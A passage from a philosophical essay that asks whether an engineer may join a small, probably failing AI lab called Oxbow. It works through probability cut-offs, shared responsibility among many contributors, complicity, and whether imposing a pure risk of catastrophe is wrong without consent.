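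People who ignore chances below a cut-off refuse the swap that would take them below it, no matter how much the devil offers. With harms, the result is harder to accept. Suppose the cut-off is 10 in a million. They would then ignore a 9 in a million chance of killing everyone, but not an 11 in a million chance of killing one person. Their rule implies that someone who had to choose between the two should risk killing everyone.

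Fanatics also face problems. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, fanatics must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Kosonen concludes in *Expected Value Fanaticism* that the debate remains unresolved.

The engineer doesn't have to resolve the mugger problem. The mugger needs absurdly large stakes to make up for an absurdly small chance, whereas the 14,400 expected deaths come from a much larger chance and count only people already alive. Someone can refuse the mugger and still think that a 1.8 in a million chance matters. To ignore that chance, the engineer needs a cut-off somewhere near Condorcet's, and a cut-off that high can rule out sensible everyday precautions. The chance that a seat belt will save someone's life on any one car journey is well below 1 in 100,000, but seat belts are worth wearing because of the protection they give over a lifetime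 of driving.

### One job, one career or one firm

The seat belt is pointless if the driver considers one journey and sensible if they consider all of them. The same problem arises at Oxbow, so the table applies a cut-off of 1 in 100,000 to different groupings of the same work. The last row uses the forecasting tournament's 3% chance of extinction from AI this century.

| What the rule considers | Added risk (per million) | May people ignore it? |
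|---|---|---|
| One of 900 days in the engineer's job | 0.002 | Yes |
| The whole job | 1.8 | Yes |
| A career of six such jobs | 10.8 | No |
| Oxbow | 1,380 (1 in 725) | No |
| The AI industry | 30,000 | No |

Judging risk one day at a time permits almost anything. If Oxbow lasts for 1,100 working days, the whole firm adds a risk of only about 1.3 in a million per day, so its founder could ignore it each day.

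Judging each job separately makes the answer depend on how many people share the work. If a firm with 11 staff carried Oxbow's total risk, a typical recruit would add a risk of 55 in a million and could not ignore it. At Oxbow, which has 330 staff, every recruit could ignore their share, although the total risk would be the same. Judging by career has a similar oddity. Five jobs like the engineer's add a risk of 9 in a million, so the sixth breaks the rule although it is no more dangerous than the first.

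If the cut-off applies to the whole firm's risk, nobody at Oxbow can dismiss that risk as too small. But the staff of a much less dangerous neolab, one that added 8 in a million to the risk, could all ignore it, even if there were 40 such firms. Applying the cut-off to the whole industry's risk would solve that problem, but then it would excuse nobody, however small their contribution.

People can also divide the harm by how it might happen. If there are 200 equally likely ways for Oxbow's work to end in catastrophe, each has a chance of about 7 in a million, and a rule that ignores chances this small ignores the firm's entire risk. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that a rule of this kind can't avoid depending on how people divide the possibilities. Kosonen considers counting all equally bad outcomes as one, which helps, but catastrophes differ in how bad they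 are.

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better version, which ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes, up to a small total probability. That version doesn't excuse the engineer. If the chance of catastrophe is already 10%, taking the job raises it to 10.00018%. Both figures are far too high to ignore, so the difference between them still counts.

The engineer can remove the difference only by sorting the possibilities another way, into those where catastrophe happens whatever the engineer does, those where it happens only if the engineer takes the job, and those where it doesn't happen. The rule then ignores the second group. Kosonen shows that rules of this kind can favour an option that is sometimes worse and never better. Suppose the cut-off is just above 2%, and a space programme offers a 3% chance that humanity lasts two billion years and a 2% chance that it lasts five billion.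 A second programme is identical, except that half of the five-billion-year cases become two-billion-year cases. The rule ignores the chance of five billion years in both programmes, so it favours the second, which has a 4% chance of two billion years rather than 3%.

A cut-off can also lead people to change their minds at a cost. Suppose the engineer's 1.8 in a million comes entirely from a 10% chance that Oxbow's first big experiment works. If it works, the risk rises to 18 in a million, which the engineer can no longer ignore. Today the engineer would pay nothing for a contract that made it easy to leave if that happened, but once it has happened, the engineer might give up a large bonus to leave. Kosonen shows that people who discount small chances can end up paying for something they could have kept for free.

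### When small chances add up

Kosonen's asteroid example suggests that small chances should be assessed across everyone involved. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many defence systems can fire at it, each at a small cost and with a tiny chance of success, and if enough of them fire, one will probably hit. If all the operators treat their own chance as zero, nobody fires. Kosonen argues that people who discount small chances can avoid such results only by asking whether everyone together has a real chance of making a difference. For AI recruits, the danger lies in acting rather than in failing to act, since each can ignore their own small contribution even though together they staff the firm.

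This makes sense only where the chances add up. If a billion people pay Pascal's mugger, the chance that any of them gets the reward hardly changes, because the mugger either has magical powers or doesn't. At Oxbow, more engineers mean more progress and so more risk, which is a good reason to consider the firm's work as a whole. Adding up the chances across firms is less straightforward. If ten neolabs depend on the same idea and that idea is mistaken, they will all fail, so the tenth adds little to the chance that at least one succeeds.

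Kosonen acknowledges the drawback that what people should do now depends on how many others face similar choices, including people they will never meet. People who count enough of these others may never ignore a small chance.

The same cut-off has to apply to people who reduce the risk. In figures that Kosonen uses, a $10,000 donation to AI safety lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, and $1 billion lowers it by at least 1 in 100,000. A donor who applied the cut-off to each $10,000 gift would see no point in giving. Anyone who thinks such a gift is worthwhile because it might prevent a catastrophe can't also dismiss the engineer's contribution as too small to count, since it is 18,000 times as large.

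### Evidence and mere possibility

Pascal has no good evidence that the mugger is magical. He assigns it a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion only because he can't rule it out. He also can't rule out that some other being will reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (2025) proposes that he may discount the offer if refusing could bring many matching rewards that he isn't aware of. He can then refuse without needing a probability cut-off.

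The engineer's chance is small for more ordinary reasons, because Oxbow will probably fail and the engineer would do only a little of its work. Some of the estimate rests on good evidence, such as the record of staff moving from neolabs to larger firms. There is also no obvious matching chance that turning down the job would cause a catastrophe, unless Oxbow is as careful as it may claim to be. An EA Forum post compares work on unlikely catastrophes to voting, which few people consider a case of Pascal's mugging even though one vote is very unlikely to decide an election.

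The evidence is weakest at the last step, from a powerful system to a catastrophe. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the 5 points of risk from Oxbow's success rest on arguments and expert opinion. That justifies trying lower figures, but not a chance anywhere near as low as the mugger's. If both success and spillovers were only a tenth as dangerous as assumed, the engineer would still add 0.18 in a million to the risk of catastrophe, or 1,440 expected deaths.

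Some long-shot firms do resemble the mugger. Suppose two founders believe they can get superintelligence out of a pattern in the prime numbers, and have no results and no method that another lab would want. Nobody can quite rule out that they will cause a catastrophe, but a recruit can reasonably ignore that chance. A neolab with promising experiments and a team that larger firms keep trying to hire is a different case, even if it will probably fail.

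*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* describes a case in between, in which the mugger asks Pascal to buy him a pint. This mugger relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and on the tiny but realistic chance that everyday actions affect it. Pascal could still reply that buying the pint might just as easily make the future worse. The engineer would need evidence to make the same argument about Oxbow.

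### Small risks to many people

People couldn't live normally if they tried to avoid every small risk. Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's paper describes it as unreasonably timid to stay at home because a car might kill you on the way to the shops. The *de minimis* principle in safety regulation similarly allows people to ignore a sufficiently small risk.

A risk that is small for each person can still be large for a population. A customer can reasonably ignore a 1 in a million chance that a product will kill them, but the manufacturer can't ignore it if 300 million people use the product, because about 300 of them will die. Kosonen gives the example of someone firing into the air above a crowd at a celebration. The bullet is very unlikely to hit any particular person but will probably hit somebody. A ban on such shooting makes sense even if everyone in the crowd would accept their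 own risk for a few seconds of excitement.

Extinction is different because everyone would die together. The engineer's work has a 1.8 in a million chance of causing it, so each person's risk of dying that way is also 1.8 in a million. A rule that limited only the risk to each person might therefore let the engineer take the job, but a rule that limited expected deaths would not.

Safety rules often avoid this difficulty by setting a standard for the whole activity. Regulators certify an aircraft as a whole, and a supplier can't excuse a weak rivet by showing that it would probably make no difference. A similar standard for AI would cover all of Oxbow's research, but it would not settle how much of the 1 in 725 each of the firm's 330 staff is responsible for.

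## How responsibility is shared among many contributors

Dividing Oxbow's 1 in 725 equally among its 330 staff makes each responsible for about 4 in a million. This assumes that Oxbow as a whole made a difference, but in a race between AI firms, it might not have.

Suppose three firms switch on a superintelligence in the same week. All three systems have the same flaw, and a billion people die, though any one of the systems would have killed them all. Each founder can truthfully say that the same people would have died without their firm. If people are responsible only for harm that would not have happened without them, nobody is responsible for the billion deaths. The philosopher Julia Nefsky calls puzzles like this "Collective Harm Cases".

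### Bandits and gunmen

Jonathan Glover discussed the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" in a 1975 paper of that name. In his best-known example, 100 bandits raid a village where 100 people are each about to eat 100 baked beans. On the first raid, each bandit eats one villager's lunch. A week later the bandits have qualms, so each takes a single bean from every plate. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, and the bandits leave "pleased to have done no harm" (quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013).

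The villagers go just as hungry after the second raid. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of course notes on the paper, explains that Glover drew a Principle of Divisibility from this. Under this principle, when small contributions add up to a noticeable harm, each counts as a fraction of that harm, even if nobody could notice it alone. Each bandit took 100 beans in each raid, so each did one lunch's worth of harm both times.

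Glover treated sharp thresholds differently. Once a candidate has a majority, further votes change nothing, and he accepted that an act which changes nothing isn't wrong. But he thought such acts were rarer than they seem. A party that loses a few voters may start to look like a loser and then lose many more, and an AI lab that loses a few researchers might lose more in the same way.

In Jonathan Glover's example, a hundred bandits each take one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover's principle is that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm. Capabilities work resembles this case as long as many engineers' small improvements add up to faster progress. But once two firms can each cause the catastrophe, a third is more like an extra vote for a candidate who already has enough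 votes to win. Glover's principle therefore applies better to the engineers than to the three founders.

An argument in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) applies to the founders. In one of his cases, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed the victim. Neither shot leaves the victim worse off, given the other. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither X nor Y acts wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself.

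This needs a limit on who belongs to the set. The victim would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did nothing wrong. Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. That leaves out Astaire and includes all three founders. This test works less well inside a firm. If Oxbow needs 230 of its 330 staff, any 101 of them could stop it by leaving, so there is no single smallest group to blame.

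Parfit later changed his mind, and his rough draft *What We Together Do* (1988) says that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. If we judge by the actual facts, the two gunmen act wrongly together, although neither does so individually. Blame is a separate question that depends on what each man intended or had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, both tried to murder someone. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly when he agreed, because he made it more likely that the other would shoot.

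The point about agreeing beforehand is useful for AI even though rival founders seldom collude. Each founder who raises money and announces a plan to build superintelligence gives the others a reason to hurry. By the time three firms are ready to build it, stopping one might change nothing, but each may have made a difference years earlier by helping to start or speed up the race.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

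Kagan (2011) argues in *Do I Make a Difference?* that many acts that seem to make no difference have a small chance of making a large one. Kagan imagines a butcher who orders chickens in crates of 25. Most purchases don't affect the next order, but every 25th one makes the butcher order another crate. A shopper who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more to suffer. The expected harm is one chicken's suffering, the same as if the butcher ordered a new chicken after every sale.

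An engineer's work could have the same structure. Suppose Oxbow can train a more dangerous model each time its staff have made 25 improvements. An engineer who makes one improvement will probably not make the next model arrive any sooner, but has a 1 in 25 chance of making the last improvement needed. On average, the engineer contributes one twenty-fifth of a new model.

Budolfson (2018) objects in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that a person may know that the threshold is far away. In Budolfson's example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. One purchase would cause one extra shirt on average only if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of taking sales past 18,000. Its real chance is almost zero, because sales never come close. The average effect of all purchases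 can therefore be a bad guide to the expected effect of one.

AI firms can have this kind of slack too. If Oxbow can't train its next model until a data centre opens in June, an engineer who finishes the code in March instead of April may not make the model arrive any sooner. But Budolfson's example depends on knowing Richard's sales figures, and few engineers know how close their firm is to a breakthrough. An engineer who has no idea where the threshold lies should use something like Kagan's calculation. Anyone who claims there is plenty of slack should be able to identify where it is.

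Slack may also make a whole group's restraint pointless. Suppose 200 engineers are willing to refuse jobs at AI labs, but the labs could replace 1,000 of them without slowing down. Then neither one refusal nor all 200 would make a difference. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the strongest reasons for thinking one person's restraint is useless usually apply to the group as well. If so, a theory that judges acts by their effects has the same implications for the individual and the group, and the fault lies with the people who would do the work anyway.

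### Degrees of responsibility

None of this gives the founders a number. The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

$$\frac{1}{k+1},$$

where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did. If the person's act was not a cause at all, the degree is 0.

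Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. For one supporter's vote to be decisive, five others would have to switch sides, which would make the result 6–5. So *k* is 5, and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, any of the six supporters could have reversed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly matches how people assign responsibility.

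For each of the three founders, *k* is 2, because the other two firms would have to stop before the catastrophe depended on that founder's firm. Each founder's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3, although none could have prevented the deaths alone.

Chockler and Halpern define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, before acting, to have. In their example, only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each thought he had a 1 in 10 chance of holding the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

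The same calculation works for a firm that will probably fail. If Oxbow has a 2% chance of becoming one of three firms that each cause the catastrophe, its expected share is

$$0.02 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.7\%.$$

Oxbow's founder can't reduce this share by refusing to look at the evidence. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) discusses a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effects, and notes that what the doctor should have known may matter more than what the doctor knew. If the evidence supports a 2% chance, a founder who believes the chance is 0.2% because that is more comfortable still has a share of 0.7%.

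The degree of responsibility can depend heavily on how the situation is described. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's gets there first. Billy has no responsibility for the broken bottle, though his aim was just as good. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 or 1, depending on which alternatives the model includes. A crude model of an AI race would likewise assign no responsibility to the losing firms, even if the winner skipped its safety tests because they were close behind. The losing firms would bear some responsibility only if the model included that pressure.

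The degree of responsibility also depends on what counts as one change. Suppose Oxbow could lose 99 staff and still build its system. An engineer there becomes decisive only if 99 colleagues leave and both rival firms stop. If each rival stopping is one change, *k* is 101 and the engineer's degree of responsibility is 1/102. If each rival stops only when 100 of its own staff leave, and each departure is a change, *k* is 299 and the degree is 1/300, although the engineer has done the same work. Halpern thinks it is useful that disagreements about responsibility become disagreements about the model, but it also means the exact figures are unreliable.

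### Shares that add up

Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1. They total 11/6 for the eleven supporters in the 11–0 vote and 6 for the six supporters in the 6–5 vote. This is reasonable if one person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. For example, if two officers must both turn a key to launch a missile, each can be fully responsible for the launch.

A court dividing a compensation bill needs shares that add up to the total. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, provides them. If the contributors join one at a time, each one's share is the amount they add on joining, averaged over every possible order. In the case of the three founders, the first to join adds the whole catastrophe and the others add nothing. Each founder comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/3. The table compares the two methods.

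| Case | Degree of responsibility, each | Shapley share, each |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters in a 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 |
| Supporters in an 11–0 vote | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Three firms, any one of which is enough | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Three firms, all of which are needed | 1 | 1/3 |

The last two rows show a weakness of the Shapley value. It gives a firm 1/3 whether that firm could have prevented the whole catastrophe or none of it.

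*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies the Shapley value to uncertain outcomes. In its example, two self-driving cars approach an icy junction and crash if neither stops. The first car has a 20% chance of failing to stop when it brakes, and the second has a 60% chance. The chance of a crash is therefore 12% if both brake, 60% if only the second brakes, 20% if only the first brakes, and 100% if neither does.

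Suppose neither car brakes. The first car's decision not to brake adds 48 points to the risk if the second car brakes and 80 if it doesn't, so its share is the average, 64 points. The second car's decision adds 8 points if the first car brakes and 40 if it doesn't, so its share is 24. The first car gets the larger share because it was better able to stop. The shares total 88 points, which is all the risk the cars could have avoided. The remaining 12 points are not assigned to either car.

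The method suits AI firms because their precautions can also fail. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% if both Oxbow and a leading lab take every precaution, 3% if only Oxbow cuts corners, 8% if only the leading lab does, and 10% if both do. If both cut corners, the leading lab's share of the risk is 6.5 percentage points, Oxbow's is 1.5, and the remaining 2 belong to neither. Mu and Najib don't claim to have formalised moral responsibility, and these shares ignore what either firm intended.

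Shares of this kind are also a bad guide to what someone should do next. Parfit imagines 100 trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Five people are available, and one of them could instead save ten other people alone. If all five stay, each has an equal share of 20 lives, which looks better than ten. But the fifth person's presence saves no more miners, and the ten other people die. In a second version, there are only four rescuers, and one of them could save 50 people elsewhere. That rescuer's share of the miners is only 25 lives, but if they left, all 100 miners would die. Kagan also rejects dividing a harm equally among its contributors, because a share of the total doesn't show what difference any one act made.

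The engineer deciding about Oxbow should therefore use the 1.8 in a million that the job would add after allowing for replacements, not an equal share of 4 in a million. Shares are more useful afterwards, for working out who should pay or apologise.

### Four people at the same firm

Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that their definitions leave out a person's intentions and alternatives. Their example is President Truman, who was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether dropping the bombs was wrong also depends on what else he could have done.

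Complicity is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others carry out. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin argue that it depends on how grave the wrong is, how much the contributor knows, how freely they act, how central their contribution is, and whether they share the wrongdoers' purpose.

This applies to Oxbow only if the firm is doing something wrong. People who think superintelligence would prevent most deaths, or that Oxbow would build it more safely than anyone else, can reject that premise. If Oxbow is wrong to impose such a risk, the gravity of the wrong is the same for everyone who works there, but the other factors differ from person to person.

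| Person | Knowledge | Voluntariness | Centrality | Shared purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | Knows the goal and the main dangers | High | Very high, at least early on | Chose the purpose |
| Core researcher | May understand the method better than the founder | High, with offers from other firms | High if few others could do the work | Usually |
| Recruiter | Knows the goal, perhaps little about the dangers | Fairly high | Depends on who joins because of the recruiter | Sometimes |
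| Cleaner | Probably knows little about the research | Lower if other jobs are scarce | Very low | Usually not |

The founder is more than an accomplice because the wrong is their own project. The core researcher comes close to that, especially if the main idea is theirs. A researcher who joins only to make the system safer doesn't share the whole purpose but may still be central to building it.

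Recruiters' contribution to the risk is easy to underestimate because they do no research. If a recruiter persuades 20 engineers to join, and each adds 1.8 in a million to the risk, the recruiter has helped add 36 in a million. The figure is much lower if a colleague would have persuaded the same people, but it could be far higher if one of the 20 solves the problem that was holding Oxbow back.

The cleaner's contribution is real, since nobody can work for long in a filthy office, but almost anyone could do the job. Katz argues that shoppers who buy from companies that do wrong similarly contribute causally to the wrong, even when so many people buy that one purchase makes no difference. A shopper can therefore be complicit in Lepora and Goodin's sense, but this leaves open whether such a small contribution is a good enough reason not to buy. I don't think the cleaner's contribution is a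 good enough reason not to take the job, because it is tiny and the cleaner neither shares the goal nor has much reason to know about the danger.

A small share can still be serious. If a catastrophe killed eight billion people, Oxbow's expected share of 0.7% would correspond to about 53 million deaths, or about 160,000 for each of its 330 staff if divided equally. This gives the core researcher good reason to take a small percentage seriously, but it is not a good measure of the cleaner's guilt, because equal division ignores everything in the table.

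### Who could have stopped it

Some organisations make decisions in a way that leaves no single person able to prevent a bad result. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) studies such cases using a strict test, under which people are responsible only if they could at some point have ensured a different outcome. In one example, a university dean lets a committee of three settle a question by majority vote. No member can guarantee either result, so no member is responsible under this test. The dean is responsible, however, because the dean could have decided the question alone.

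Naumov and Tao prove that when everyone can see what has happened so far, such gaps disappear only if every possible course of events includes a point at which someone has the power to decide the outcome either way. A founder who could have cancelled a dangerous release therefore stays responsible after handing the decision to a safety committee. The three founders at the start of this section are harder to hold responsible in this way, because none of them could have stopped the other two. A government with the power to halt all three firms would close the gap.

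In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who rated how responsible seven groups were for addressing each of 24 risks, from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). The experts held governance bodies and developers of general-purpose AI most responsible, with median ratings of 4 or 5 for most of the risks. Members of the public affected by AI mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts thought they were among the most vulnerable.

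These ratings of who should deal with the risks don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a high rating for regulators doesn't lower the rating for developers. One expert compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for sharing misinformation but the platforms are the best place to intervene. Saeri and colleagues add that developers have a reason not to act on their responsibility, since a firm that slows down for safety bears the burden itself while most of the benefit goes to others.

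The experts assigned comparatively little responsibility to the companies that supply computing power and data. That is surprising if responsibility depends partly on who could stop the harm. Oxbow's founder can stop only Oxbow, but a supplier that every leading lab depends on might be able to slow all of them.

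## Whether taking the risk is wrong if no harm follows

Suppose Oxbow runs out of money. Its central idea never worked, no other lab wants it, and the staff leave for jobs outside AI. The firm's work carried a risk, but that risk is over and nobody was harmed. An engineer who spent years there might wonder whether there is anything to regret.

A *pure risk* is a risk that someone imposes on others but that never results in harm. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's example is a game of Russian roulette. A man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and the sleeper never learns what happened. Hardly anyone thinks the lack of harm makes this acceptable. Smith points out in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that no amount of fun could justify it, that a bystander could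 have used force to prevent it, and that the state could fairly punish the man.

Unlike the man who pulled the trigger, Oxbow's staff had a serious purpose, ran a risk of disaster far below one in six, and would have died along with everyone else if disaster had struck. How much these differences help their case depends on why it was wrong to pull the trigger.

### Harm and lost options

The risk may itself have been a harm. Finkelstein (2003) defends this view in *Is risk a harm?*, arguing that people prefer not to be in danger, so endangering them leaves them worse off even if nothing comes of it. Bowen (2022) notes in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’* that some people think the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. If risk is a harm, the state can stop the man with the revolver on that ground alone.

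But a newborn baby has no preferences about risk, and it is just as wrong to play Russian roulette with a baby. A thrill-seeker might even be pleased by the risk. It is also unclear which risk a person's preference is about. Imagine that half of all flights in unrepaired planes crash, but only 5% of all Thursday flights do. A Thursday flight in an unrepaired plane belongs to both groups. If a passenger on that flight objects to a 50% chance of dying but would accept 5%, whether the airline has harmed her seems to depend on how we describe the flight.

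Bowen uses a standard test, on which an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. He concludes that risk is either never harmful or harmful in too few cases to explain why imposing it matters morally. Danger can harm people by frightening them, but Bowen treats the fright as an effect of the risk, and the sleeper felt none. Many people are afraid of AI, so Oxbow may have done some harm of this kind. But if fear were all that made its work wrong, Oxbow could have made the work permissible by keeping its plans secret.

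Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that people who expose others to danger without their consent can harm them in a less obvious way, by denying them the moral status they are entitled to and so injuring their dignity. But the argument covers only people who create a risk in order to cause the harm, and presumably nobody joined Oxbow with that aim.

In *The Moral Significance of Risking*, Oberdiek (2012) argues instead that risk can reduce people's autonomy by narrowing their options. A trap on a path takes away the option of walking there safely, even if nobody ever steps in it. A reviewer on the legal-scholarship site Jotwell objects that some pure risks leave the victim with as many choices as before. Oberdiek accepts that not every risk narrows someone's options, since a trap in a remote forest makes no difference to someone who lives and works in a city. The account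 also has trouble with degrees of risk, because if all that matters is that the path is no longer safe, a trap that works once in 200 times removes that option just as fully as one that works half the time.

The risk of extinction fits this explanation badly. A trap closes one path and leaves others open, whereas Oxbow's work made everything anyone might do very slightly more dangerous. That could count as a severe loss of options, because nowhere on Earth was safe from the risk, or as no loss, because every option stayed as good as before compared with the others. In practice nobody gave anything up because of Oxbow, so lost options can hardly be the main objection to what it did.

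### A right not to be put at risk

If the sleeper found out, he would probably say that the man had no right to do that to him. Perhaps people have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others. But making toast carries a risk, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour, and the neighbour has no right to forbid it.

Smith objects to the obvious solution, which is to limit the right to risks above some threshold, say 1 in 500,000. Suppose the loaded revolver is mixed in with 99,999 empty ones, and the man picks one at random to fire at the sleeper. With six chambers in each, the chance that he kills the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it is still wrong for him to do this for fun.

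The philosopher David McCarthy accepts that every risk infringes a right, but thinks that good enough reasons can justify infringing it. For example, someone who will die without a drug may take it from a neighbour's large stock if there is no time to ask. Smith objects that on this view people infringe their neighbours' rights for a slice of toast, which gives rights very little weight. McCarthy also suggests that roulette is worse because the player intends to impose the risk. But suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he plays roulette on the sleeper with the 100,000 revolvers. He wants only the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, yet Smith thinks his conduct is hardly any better.

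Smith's own solution is that an outcome can be risky in a second sense, if it would need no special explanation. The sleeper's death would need none, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a neighbour died because someone made toast, the explanation would have to include something like faulty wiring and a fire that nobody noticed in time. Smith proposes that people have a right against risks that are high in this sense, however improbable the harm is. He does not claim that probability is irrelevant. His admittedly speculative reason for such a right is that someone who makes toast is not fully responsible for a death that also required faulty wiring, whereas the man with the revolver would be fully responsible however many guns he chose from.

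This would not reassure Oxbow's staff. A breakthrough there would surprise most outsiders, but the firm was trying to achieve one. One of the main disputes about AI is whether a catastrophe would then need a special explanation. People who think a superintelligence will have dangerous goals unless someone first solves a very hard problem would see disaster as the normal result. Those who expect ordinary engineering to keep it under control would want to know what went wrong. Oxbow's low chance of success does not justify comparing it to a toaster. Only someone in the second group can fairly make that comparison.

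### Risking a wrong because the act itself is wrong

The simplest explanation may be that it is wrong to risk killing people because it is wrong to kill them. Philosophers have recently developed this idea under the name *Unificationism*. On this view, the wrongness of killing can explain why the man acted wrongly even though he killed nobody, because "killing is wrong" is a general truth that holds whether or not he kills the sleeper.

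An earlier version of the idea was that risking an act is wrong because it raises the chance of whatever would make the act wrong. That works if the act would be wrong because someone dies, but not if it would be wrong because of a cruel motive, since a man who fires out of cruelty is already cruel. The general version can allow for both.

The same reasoning applies to people who only think they are taking a risk. Suppose the man's revolver is a toy that he believes is real. The sleeper is never in danger, but the man still does something wrong, for the same reason as before. Failed AI firms can resemble either case. Oxbow's staff were like the man who hit an empty chamber if their idea was sound and the firm ran out of money, and like the man with the toy if the idea could never have worked. Either way, if the evidence at the time suggested a 2% chance that the idea would work, they had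 the same reason not to pursue it.

This explanation is the most useful one for AI. It covers babies, people who have never heard of Oxbow and people who don't mind danger, and it implies that risking a billion deaths is worse than risking one. But it gives only a reason against taking the risk, which a stronger reason can outweigh. It doesn't settle how strong that reason is when the chance is 1 in 725.

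### A risk that nobody can opt out of

Any theory that condemns imposing risks has to explain why driving is permissible. In *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Holm considers two answers to the objection that a right against risk would forbid all ordinary activities. The right might apply only to risks above a threshold, or it might give way to other considerations, in which case whoever infringes it owes compensation. Defenders of driving can also argue that drivers endanger one another about equally, that road users accept the danger, and that nearly everyone benefits from cars.

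Oxbow has little basis for claiming that the risk was a fair exchange, because its staff endangered eight billion people, almost none of whom were building a superintelligence themselves. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, gives "Heads, I win; Tails, you lose" as a familiar example of an unfair way to share risk. Oxbow's investors stood to make a fortune if the project went well, but everyone would have died if it didn't. The investors would have died too, so the arrangement was less one-sided than when a factory owner poisons a distant town, but their deaths would not have compensated anyone else.

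The question of consent is no easier. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a bridge that has begun to open. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver at least asks. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was then about to release GPT-5 and had asked very few, if any, of the people it might endanger. OpenAI has since released GPT-5 without a catastrophe, so any risk of catastrophe from the release was a pure risk, meaning one that did not materialize.

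Yet Häggström thinks AI companies need collective consent rather than everyone's agreement. If each person had a veto, no project that affects many people could go ahead, and most technological progress would stop. If some people have no veto, it is misleading to call the arrangement informed consent. Collective consent would come through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In August 2025 he saw neither condition met. Even an ideal election would exclude most of the people Oxbow endangers, because they live outside the country where it operates, and children can't vote anywhere.

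Oxbow's best reply is that its work might greatly benefit many of the people it puts at risk, for example if superintelligence could cure most diseases. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI. He sets his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Someone who shares that view could reasonably think Oxbow's work was permissible. But these benefits depend on success, so they are a weaker justification at a firm that will probably fail. A good expected result also doesn't always replace consent, just as a surgeon can't operate on an unwilling patient even if the operation is very likely to succeed.

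Häggström would not object to a release with a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of ending civilisation, which is probably less than the chance of starting a global disaster by crossing the street. At 1 in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he takes very seriously but does not treat as decisive. He doesn't say how much risk he would accept, except that it is far below the current level, which he puts in double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

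Häggström also warns against applying a limit to each release separately. If every new model from every company is allowed to carry a 2% risk of extinction, humanity is more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases. Aaronson's 2% was for continued AI development as a whole. Fifteen firms like Oxbow, at 0.138 points each, would use up that 2% before counting OpenAI, Google or anyone else.

It is far from clear that Oxbow's staff and investors had an adequate justification for taking the risk. Any such justification must be one they could have given before they knew the outcome, and it would have been just as good if the work had ended in disaster. The firm's failure therefore cannot justify their decision.

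### Two equally reckless firms

Now suppose the justification clearly fails. Oxbow and a rival called Millrace both believe that superintelligence might kill everyone, and both skip safety work to save money. The evidence for their ideas is equally good. Millrace's idea turns out to be right, and its system kills a billion people, while Oxbow's is wrong, so its work kills nobody.

Most people would blame Millrace far more, although the two firms made the same choices for the same reasons. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people seem to deserve more or less blame because of something they did not control.

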